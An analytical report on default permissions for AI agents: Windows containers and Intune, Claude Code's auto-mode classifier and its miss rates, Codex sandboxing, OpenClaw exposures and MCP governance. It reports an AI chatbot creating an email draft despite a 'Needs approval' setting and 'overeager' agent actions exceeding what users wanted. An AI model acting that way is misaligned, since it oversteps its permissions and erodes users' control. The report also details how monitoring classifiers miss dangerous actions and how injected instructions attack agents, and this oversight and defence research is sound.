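Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) sets out the rules on connectors. By default, Windows shows agents only connectors that are signed, declare what they need and can run in isolation. Developers can relax these checks on their own machines, and employers can relax them for chosen groups of staff.

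Employers set agents' permissions through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers. An administrator can write a containment policy that covers all known agents that use the containers, or only particular ones (Nair 2026, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*). For each folder, the administrator chooses no access, read-only access, or read and write access. A company can therefore keep an agent out of a single folder, which home users could not do with the December controls.

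Most companies can't rely on this yet. In November Microsoft (2026) said the Intune policies were rolling out for supported agents and that it was still expanding enforcement, while Nair described them as being in private preview. Burgerhout (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that a permissive mode, which lets administrators watch what an agent does before they block anything, is already generally available. Releasing this mode first is sensible, because a company that starts by blocking may find out too late which of its tools needed the access, but it also means that some employers will record an agent's mistakes before they can prevent them.

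Employers have a cruder tool for agents that don't use the containers. Intune can mark a computer as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent, and Microsoft's identity service, Entra, then denies that computer access to company data until the employee removes the agent. Microsoft's example identifies banned programs by the product codes in their installers, which could miss an agent copied onto the machine without an installer. Burgerhout points out that Microsoft's summary of the announcements explains neither how discovery works nor what counts as an agent.

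Blocking the computer isn't always enough either. Nair gives the example of an employee whose device is blocked from company email, so they ask an agent to fetch the messages instead. If the agent has its own identity, the employer can block the agent too.

Agent 365, Microsoft's console for managing agents, supplies such identities. According to Microsoft (2026), customers have registered more than 50 million agents since its launch in May. They include agents built on platforms from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and for some platforms the console also shows what people asked an agent to do and which models and tools it used. One list is much easier for an employer to manage than ten, but it also means that customers approve, restrict and compare rivals' agents in a console Microsoft supplies. Every preset in that console now affects competitors' products as well as Microsoft's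 own, although the employer still makes the decisions and nothing published suggests that Microsoft has used its position against a rival.

### Nvidia's policy in Microsoft's container

OpenShell on Windows shows how two suppliers' defaults combine. Suppose an employee runs an agent in OpenShell on a company laptop, and Nvidia's default policy carries over to Windows unchanged. Nvidia, as the developer, then declares the limits, and Windows enforces them. If the employer also has an Intune policy that covers OpenShell, the agent can do only what both policies permit.

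The agent's harness may narrow the agent's permissions further. If the employer makes the agent's working folder read-only, the agent can't save its report there, even though Nvidia's policy allows it. If the employee runs Codex instead, Nvidia's list still blocks Codex from reaching its model. The employer can't fix that by loosening its own policy in Intune and has to edit OpenShell's policy instead.

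Without an Intune policy, only Nvidia's list applies, but Microsoft still affects how much of it Windows can enforce. In the June notes, Microsoft listed filtering by network address as not yet supported on Windows, although Holmwood found code for it. A container alone might therefore not have enforced a rule such as "Git may contact only GitHub", but it could send traffic through a proxy such as OpenShell's.

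In its June announcement, Microsoft describes OpenShell as built on the containers but doesn't explain how Windows translates Nvidia's policy. When something fails, the employee may not know whether to blame Nvidia, Microsoft or the company's own administrator. Millward reports that agents in the containers will be able to explain that a permission is missing and, where supported, ask the user or administrator for it. This should help if the agent can tell which policy blocked the action.

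### Whether Copilot meets the same limits

Copilot is a first-party agent on Windows, meaning that the company that makes it, Microsoft, also controls the layer it runs on. The published rules mostly treat it like other agents. Copilot Actions was the first agent to run under a separate Windows account, and since December 2025 it has needed consent for the six folders. GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft also owns, uses the same containers as Codex. Burgerhout reports that Microsoft's security software, Defender, can monitor or block both GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Claude Code.

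There is less evidence about the Copilot that comes with Windows. Millward describes new features that let it use a person's files and recent activity, organize files, and diagnose problems with the PC, all with the user's permission. Millward lists products that support the containers now and others that will soon. This Copilot is on neither list, though Millward doesn't claim that either is complete. If it does its local work outside a container, an employer's containment policy wouldn't apply to that work, and the employer would have to rely on other controls.

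Equal limits are also only half of equal treatment. A rival could face the same restrictions as Copilot and still lose if Copilot can use information that no rival can get. If G(x) stands for everything a user is able to grant agent x, fair access for a rival requires that

G(Copilot) ⊆ G(rival)

The user might still grant the rival less, but that would be the user's decision. Microsoft's announcements contain no such commitment. They do show that Copilot had a head start, since Microsoft built the agent workspace for Copilot Actions and in October 2025 promised other developers a private preview "soon". Companies normally test new features on their own products first, so the delay proves little. A lasting difference, such as in which agents may read a user's recent activity, would be more serious.

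### The fight over the Windows kernel

Microsoft had a similar dispute with makers of security software. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that runs there can observe and control almost everything else. Antivirus companies want to run code in the kernel because it helps them catch malware that hides from ordinary programs. In 2006, as it was entering the security market itself, Microsoft stopped outside software from modifying the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee objected that this would cripple their products, and Microsoft agreed to build official interfaces for them.

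In December 2009, while settling a case about web browsers with the European Commission, Microsoft also gave a broad undertaking on interoperability, meaning access for other companies' products to the functions a platform's own products use. It promised that security companies could use the same Windows interfaces as Microsoft's own security products. If A(x) is the set of interfaces open to x, the promise was that

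A(Microsoft's security products) ⊆ A(rival security products)

Microsoft can keep this promise by letting rivals into the kernel or by taking its own products out.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed the danger of kernel access. Because part of CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the error crashed the whole operating system on about 8.5 million PCs, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's understanding with the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law. The Commission's reply is more convincing, because the understanding required Microsoft to give equal access, not kernel access.

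Microsoft has since begun to move antivirus software out of the Windows kernel. In June 2025 it released a private preview of a platform that runs such software as an ordinary program, so that a bug crashes the antivirus program but not Windows. Burgerhout lists the platform as generally available since November 2026. Microsoft has said it will continue to support outside drivers in the kernel for needs its own alternatives don't cover. It did not say in that announcement whether Defender would also move out of the kernel, and how the 2009 promise applies would depend on that.

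As with antivirus software, restricting agents can improve security and still help the company that imposes the restrictions. Open access let one supplier's mistake stop millions of computers, and an agent with a user's full rights could also do great damage. But Microsoft competes with the companies whose access it decides to limit. It relies on signatures in both cases. Antivirus companies must meet its conditions to keep the right to sign their drivers. Under its October 2025 principles, agents that integrate with Windows need a signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block those that behave badly. Microsoft did not explain in those principles who judges the behaviour or how a developer could appeal.

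The passage on security software in the 2009 undertaking gives the maker of a rival agent little to rely on. The European Union's newer Digital Markets Act might help more. The EU has designated Windows as a platform under the act, which is also the basis for its order to open Android to rival assistants.

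## Coding agents and the defaults their makers ship

Windows can provide a container, but the maker of a coding agent's harness decides whether the agent runs in one and when it must stop and ask for permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub have decided differently for Claude Code, Codex and the Copilot cloud agent. The Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub's servers and delivers a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before it becomes part of the code.

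Anthropic also reversed its decision in 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called asking the user before every file write and shell command "a safe default". Five months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The AI Agent Index's finding that command-line tools ask before editing files or running commands therefore no longer applies to Claude Code.

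### What each agent may do before anyone changes a setting

The table gives Claude Code's defaults as Anthropic documented them in November 2026. The Codex defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and OpenAI's *Permissions* still listed the same defaults in September. The Copilot defaults come from GitHub and from Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

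| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | free in the working folder, with a few protected exceptions | free in the working folder, with a few protected exceptions | can push changes only to branches whose names start with "copilot/" |
| Running commands | a classifier reviews most commands | free inside the sandbox | on GitHub's servers |
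| Network access | a classifier reviews it | off until a person agrees | a firewall with a list of allowed addresses |
| When a person decides | after repeated blocks, and at the first attempt to read outside the working folder | when Codex needs the network or wants to write outside the working folder | before automated workflows run on the agent's code, and at review of the pull request |
| Operating-system sandbox on without a request | no | yes | doesn't run on the user's computer |

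OpenAI relies on a boundary that the operating system enforces. Codex works inside this boundary without asking permission, and the same limits apply to every program it starts. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access to install what the task needs, and the connection closes before the agent takes over.

Anthropic also has a sandbox, which its *Beyond permission prompts* presented as an improvement in both security and productivity. But users have to turn it on, and it covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools work outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the deployer has chosen otherwise. Nvidia made a similar choice when it set OpenShell's file limits to "best effort". Anthropic says it doesn't rely on the sandbox because someone must configure each new capability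 and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

GitHub lets the people who run each code repository decide whether to keep the Copilot firewall. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators can instead set one rule for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

The company that wanted a package installed and a report emailed would see three different results. Codex would stop to ask a person before the download and again before the email. The Copilot cloud agent could probably download the package, because GitHub's list of allowed addresses is partly meant for such downloads. The email would fail unless someone had added the mail server to the list, and GitHub would then put a warning in the pull request. Claude Code's classifier would judge both steps. It would probably allow the email, since the company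 asked for it, but it might block it if the report contained sensitive details that the company hadn't mentioned in its request.

### What people did with the prompts

Anthropic justified the change mainly with data on how people had used the old default. It published these figures in March and August 2026.

| Measure | Result | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93% | not given, published in March |
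| The same measure | 97% | not given, published in August |
| Plans that users rejected when the agent asked for approval | 39% | not given |
| Users who had written a rule letting some shell commands skip the prompt | 49.5% | active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Users who had ever turned off all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | not given |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks off | 25% | not given |

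Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without looking. The figure alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The 39% figure for plans isn't conclusive either, since people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI offers an optional counterpart to auto mode, called Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI reported that this agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, and counted that as a success.

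The figures on rules and skipped checks are stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends turning off the checks only in isolated containers and virtual machines, and it is hard to believe that the quarter of interactive sessions with checks off all ran in one. Many of the rules were also very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with rules. About 48% of active users had practically removed the prompt for shell commands in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

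The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Because this growth was measured over calendar time, it could come from individuals loosening their settings as they gain experience or from newer users starting out with looser ones.

### How a classifier takes the person's place

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the deployer's own rules. A rule can refuse an action, allow it or require a prompt.
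2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

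Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on. Otherwise a user who once allowed all Python programs would have exempted the most dangerous commands from review.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons: the agent's explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and a malicious web page could contain instructions that influence it. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent proposes deleting a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

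The classifier, which can block the agent, also receives the plain-language rules in CLAUDE.md, but applying them still depends on a model's judgment. The same is true of limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier also applies. Those limits can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

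### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

The figures that circulate for auto mode, a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% false-negative rate, come from Anthropic itself and date from March 2026. A false positive is a harmless action that the system blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Anthropic tested three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, of which the system wrongly blocked 0.4%
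- 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, of which it missed 17%
- 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, of which it missed 5.7%

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions of the kind Anthropic tested, that the March rates apply, and that every dangerous action is of the overeager type. Anthropic doesn't publish how many actions are dangerous, so the table shows results for two assumed values.

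| Average result per 1,000 actions | If 10 are dangerous | If 1 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4 | 999 × 0.004 ≈ 4 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 | 0.83 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Share of blocks that were right | 68% | 17% |

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of only 0.4%. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 actions.

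The 17% is also a rough estimate. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases a standard 95% interval is about 9% to 30%, so on average one to three of every ten dangerous actions might run.

Anthropic could have missed fewer overeager actions by blocking more. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6% of them but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In the example with ten dangerous actions, dropping the second stage would let one fewer of them run but cause about 80 more false alarms. A hospital or a bank might reject Anthropic's tradeoff, but most developers would probably accept it, because a tool that wrongly stops 84 times per 1,000 actions soon loses its users.

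In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning the pull request, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It has since changed the classifier and the model behind it, so the error rates may now be lower.

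besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test. The experimenters deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. This is a second-hand account of tasks designed to be confusing, so the figure says little about ordinary work. It does fit Anthropic's own explanation that the classifier struggles where the user's permission is unclear.

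### Whether the classifier does better than people

Auto mode's miss rate of 17% is worse than a careful expert's but better than that of someone who approves everything. Anthropic acknowledges this, and in March it called auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

To find out how ordinary users compare, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

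The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "yes", so people are probably more careful with their own files than the study suggests. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop within sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands refused early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers have seen much the same with phone users, whose attention to permission prompts was often poor to begin with.

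Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the gap can't all be attributed to the classifier.

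A third comparison is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working, and made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. But even with all permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

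The evidence supports auto mode over the old default for the many users who had stopped reading the prompts, but not over a sandbox. On a laptop with Claude Code's defaults, a dangerous command that gets past the classifier runs with nearly all the user's own rights. A command that Codex runs inside its default sandbox can damage files in the working folder but can't send them over the network. OpenAI's Auto-review keeps the sandbox and replaces only the person who decides about exceptions. OpenAI reported that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, so a sandbox doesn't have to interrupt users constantly. Claude Code users can get a similar combination by turning on both the sandbox and auto mode.

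### Who can change the mode

A Claude Code user can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, or make it the permanent starting mode. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or forbid auto mode. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or switch off all the checks. In a terminal, however, that file can override the user's choice of manual approval with a mode that edits files in the working folder without asking, so downloaded code can loosen the rules somewhat. Only Anthropic can change the limits of three and 20 blocks, which makes them locked defaults, and it can also withdraw auto mode remotely.

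Some sessions still start with manual approval, including unattended scripts and sessions in organisations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In a script, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the deployer has allowed it in advance.

Anthropic changed the default only for people who had never chosen a mode, though it asked some of the others whether they wanted to switch. It had a commercial reason for the change, because auto mode makes it practical to leave its models working for hours, and it reports that teams using the mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It also published far more evidence for the change than suppliers usually offer for a default. But Anthropic, which gains from fewer interruptions, decided how much risk was acceptable, and users had no say beforehand.

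Both companies let outsiders inspect the rules. Anthropic provides a command that prints the classifier's full lists, and OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy with Codex's source code. Businesses can adapt parts of both the lists and the policy.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors, and found that 15 already rely on technology in commercial service. This holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, because a determined deployer can remove or evade many of the controls. Sandboxes are also widely available, so the important difference for most deployers is whether the sandbox is on by default. OpenAI includes one in Codex, Anthropic has published the code for its own, Microsoft builds containers into Windows, and Google developed gVisor.

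### Permission settings that mislead users

A user can overrule a default only if the settings work as described. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the settings of five products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for office work), ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment with new accounts and gave it limited access to data, for example to a Gmail account created for the experiment. They then gave it the same tasks under every available setting, revoked its access and checked whether the access was gone.

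In the most troubling result, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that no approval was required, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to approve every step had no way to ensure that.

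The other products had different problems:

- In Claude Cowork, users couldn't withdraw an old session's access to a folder from within the app.
- ChatGPT required approval for every action that its permissions covered and offered no way to give it in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings at all and opened Gmail freely.
- Codex had a clear switch for Auto-review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session at once.

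Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents push users towards one of two extremes, either constant prompts or an AI reviewer they can barely control. The five products they studied come from only two companies and don't include Claude Code, whose auto mode users can freely turn off. Michael and Roesner also couldn't look inside the products, which may have changed since. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Stating that default is at least more honest than the automatic review in June, which the chatbot's users couldn't see.

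Their review of 21 research proposals suggests that better designs are possible. Twelve enforce permissions through fixed rules or the user's own decisions rather than an AI model's judgment, 12 reduce the work of writing rules, and five do both. But only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, as most of the commercial products do.

### One policy on three harnesses

A deployer who uses several coding agents might try to replace their makers' defaults with one policy for all of them. TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers, offers a common format for such a policy. The deployer marks commands and broad abilities as "allow", "ask" or "deny" and chooses a default for everything else. TanStack's software then translates the policy into each agent's own settings.

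According to TanStack's *Policy*, if a harness can't express a rule, the software skips that rule in the translation, shows a warning and starts the agent anyway.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to work freely but never to use curl, a common program for sending and fetching data over the network. The developer puts "curl" on the deny list and sets the default to "allow". The intended policy is

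P(intended) = all commands − curl commands

Claude Code enforces this. On Codex and on Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, the approval settings stay fully permissive and the deny list has no effect:

P(enforced) = all commands

The agent can therefore use curl to send the company's files anywhere its sandbox allows. The developer has written a correct rule and may believe it applies to all three agents. Such a mistake is especially easy to miss with Codex, because its own default is the strict one, with the network off and a person deciding on exceptions.

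The loss can also make permissions stricter than the developer chose. TanStack can run agents in Docker's sandboxes, whose network rules can allow or block a destination but can't prompt a person for approval. If a developer sets the network to "ask", Docker allows a short list of addresses and blocks the rest. That is inconvenient but safe, whereas the missing curl rule leaves a gap that may go unnoticed until data has leaked.

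TanStack recommends Claude Code for developers who need to block particular commands. A format that should make it easy to switch vendors therefore leaves these developers dependent on one vendor. They can partly avoid this by blocking the action in the sandbox instead. If they block an address in Docker's network rules, no harness has to translate the rule, and it applies to a Python script as well as curl. But Docker's rules apply only to network traffic, so blocking a command that deletes local files still depends on the harness.

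## Open-source agents and protocols without one vendor in charge

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one company's harness can choose an agent whose code and defaults are public. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools, is also open. Outsiders soon found weak defaults in both and argued about them in public. But the corrections reached existing users slowly, and one of OpenClaw's lasted only five days.

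### What OpenClaw could do when first installed

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can work with the user's files, email, calendar and command line. By May 2026, only five GitHub projects had more stars, the site's measure of popularity, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

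OpenClaw's default settings fairly strictly limit who can instruct the agent but place few limits on what it can then do. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the stranger's messages until the owner approves the code. The quick setup also creates an access token for the control page. But the sandbox is optional, and without it the agent runs commands directly on the owner's computer with no permission prompt. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because it assumes that one trusted person controls each installation.

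That assumption protects the owner less than it seems to. The same page warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry malicious instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. For example, a stranger who can't get past the pairing step can still put instructions in an email that the agent will read.

If the company with the package and the report runs the job on a laptop with these defaults, the agent installs the package, writes the report and emails it through port 587 without asking anyone. Codex would stop before the download and again before the email.

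Users can also add "skills", which are written instructions that may come with programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million of them, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones, as Pirch and colleagues report. At the end of March, a test version of OpenClaw began blocking plugins, and the extra software that some skills need, if they failed a safety scan (OpenClaw, 2026). Users can override the block, and a scan for dangerous code is unlikely to catch a skill whose harm lies in its plain-language instructions.

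### How many installations strangers could reach

An OpenClaw installation is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach its control page. The security company Censys searched for web pages with the control page's title and saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). SecurityScorecard, another security company, soon found almost twice as many (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). Two later counts are on longform.social.

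| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Exposed installations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | title of the control page |
| early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses | began with the page title |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | differs from Censys's |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | technical fingerprints in the replies |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that exposure halved after February, since the two companies used different methods.

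Exposed installations had not necessarily been broken into, and most of those Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 it found, or about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity, which may have been unrelated to OpenClaw. More worryingly, it found that 63% were vulnerable. An attacker who exploited the flaws could take over the computer and everything the agent was allowed to use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

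### Which harm came from the defaults

Censys and SecurityScorecard disagree about why so many OpenClaw installations were exposed. Censys found that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which would mean the people who deployed it were responsible for the exposure. Techzine reported that SecurityScorecard blamed the default, which it said accepted connections from any network.

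Both may be describing real installations. According to a later version of OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation stays local, but the project's container images, the ready-made copies that people often run on cloud servers, accept outside connections by default. If the January images did the same, many people exposed their installations without changing any settings. SiliconANGLE reported that the exposed installations were concentrated at large hosting providers, which fits this explanation and suggests that people were reusing the same insecure setup.

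Hosting companies write some of these setups. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, publishes a guide that opens OpenClaw to the network behind a token and relaxes its device checks. E2B recommends restoring the checks after testing, but a customer who stops reading once the agent works will keep E2B's looser settings as the default.

Responsibility for the main problems is therefore divided.

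| Problem | Who caused it |
|---|---|
| Commands run without a sandbox or a prompt | the project, through its default |
| Exposed control page on an ordinary installation | the deployer |
| Exposed control page in a container | the project's container default or a host's setup, if the deployer left it alone |
| Missing security fixes | the deployer, and partly the project |
| Malicious skills | their authors, helped by an installer that didn't block failed scans until the end of March |

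The project is partly responsible for the missing fixes because it didn't install them automatically. The fixes for the flaws that SecurityScorecard checked came out on 29 January, less than two weeks before its count, so many deployers had not yet installed them. In late February the project added an automatic updater for some installations, but OpenClaw (2026) lists it as off by default.

### The strict default that lasted five days

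On 3 March 2026, OpenClaw restricted the agent's default permissions on new local installations. These would start with a "messaging" profile instead of broad coding and system tools, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The agent could send messages and look up earlier conversations, but it couldn't open files or run commands until the owner chose a wider profile.

Users objected at once. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026) collected complaints that the agent now talked about work instead of doing it. One user asked it to read a file in its own workspace and found that it had no tool for reading. The collection is informal, so it doesn't establish how many users minded, but the project responded quickly by changing the default to a "coding" profile that restored the file and command tools. OpenClaw's *build* (2026) dates the version with this change to 8 March.

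The developers filed the reversal as a bug fix. According to OpenClaw's *fix*, the coding profile lets new users keep these tools without giving them the unrestricted "full" profile. That is a reasonable compromise for people who install an agent to get work done, but it also returned the most dangerous tools to people who had never asked for them.

OpenClaw also loosened its rules for approving commands. In an early version, the agent could run commands on an approved list and had to ask about the rest, according to OpenClaw's *fix* for command security. By May, it ran any command on the owner's computer without asking, which OpenClaw's *exec approvals* calls "YOLO mode".

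The project has since added a middle option, much like Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer approves low-risk commands and leaves doubtful ones to a person. OpenClaw recommends this option for businesses, but writes in *safer than yolo auto mode for exec approvals* that "we are not forcing that switch yet".

The public code and notes let anyone trace these changes and object to them, which users of a closed product usually can't do, but the maintainers still decide. Their security page lists the kinds of reports they normally close without action, including attacks that manipulate the model but don't get around a permission check, a login or a sandbox. The users who complained in March had lost a feature they wanted, while someone whose private emails might leak from a friend's agent is much less likely to follow the project's bug reports.

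### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to build a separate connection between every agent and every tool. The application a person uses, such as Claude Code, is the host. A server is a program that offers tools, such as sending email, and the host connects to it through a component called a client. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites a directory that listed more than 6,000 servers.

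The November 2025 version of the specification treats authorization and consent as follows.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| A server checks who is calling it | optional |
| A remote server that does check uses MCP's form of OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons | recommended |
| A server using OAuth rejects access tokens issued for another service | required |
| A server on the user's own computer uses MCP's authorization scheme | advised against, since it can take credentials from the computer |
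| The host gets the user's consent before it uses a tool | required, but the protocol can't enforce it |
| A person can refuse each use of a tool | recommended |

A server that lets in anyone on the internet can comply with the MCP specification. Consent depends on the host application, which Bühler and colleagues describe as responsible for enforcing policy, so two applications that support MCP can ask for permission at quite different points.

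A server on the user's own computer raises a different problem. It usually runs as an ordinary program with all the rights of the agent that started it. If the company's agent sends its report through such a server, the server needs only a connection to the mail provider, but what it gets is

P(mail server) = P(agent)

It can therefore also read the company's files. Bühler and colleagues cite two studies, one by Hasan and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, which found that excessive rights and missing access control were widespread among MCP servers.

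AgentBound, a proposed remedy, gives each server a manifest listing the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and a sandbox blocks everything else. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a malicious map server that appears to contact Google but sends requests to another address. The sandbox would block those requests because the manifest doesn't list that address.

The AgentBound study collected the 296 most popular servers, generated manifests automatically from their source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. The developers who replied accepted 80.9% of their manifests without changes. The sandbox added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds and required no changes to the servers, so neither speed nor the work of modifying servers is a good reason to leave them unrestricted. Like other sandboxes, though, AgentBound can't stop a server from misusing the access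 it legitimately needs.

### Who decides about the protocol now

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. Its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

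The foundation's board handles the budget, membership and new projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of the specification, under voting rules that predate the move. Anyone may propose a change, but the core maintainers can overrule other maintainers by majority vote, and the lead maintainers can veto any decision. At the time of the move, the lead maintainers were David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic.

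The donation ended Anthropic's ownership, but the same people still write the rules. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, so no company has a right to one. Employees of one company could still form a majority, a problem Google promised to address for gVisor by counting votes by organisation.

For most deployers, votes on the MCP specification matter less than the decisions of the companies that make hosts, the applications that connect to MCP servers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make hosts, and each decides when its own host asks users for consent. A deployer could win a vote on the specification and still get the consent prompts the host's maker chose.

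### What the right to fork is worth

A deployer can read an open default, change it on its own machines, or publish a modified version of the whole program (a fork). Open code also helps people who never read it, because researchers such as Pirch and colleagues can examine it for them. Changing a default rarely requires a fork. For example, OpenClaw publishes a strict configuration that keeps the agent local and refuses all commands, and says it takes 60 seconds to apply.

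A fork is useful when the maintainers refuse a change that settings can't make, and the threat of one gives them a reason to consider such changes. But maintaining a fork takes a lot of work. The 3 March release alone contained a long list of fixes and four changes marked as breaking, meaning that they could stop existing setups from working. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities in about six months, or roughly four a week. Whoever maintains a fork has to keep checking and merging the fixes, or its users will be less secure despite the better default.

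Other developers have built alternatives to OpenClaw, some with stricter designs. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three alternatives, and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. IronClaw, which makes security a main goal, uses a sandbox to restrict tools to the agent's workspace and a list of approved addresses. But the sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those that run through a server using MCP, a permissive protocol.

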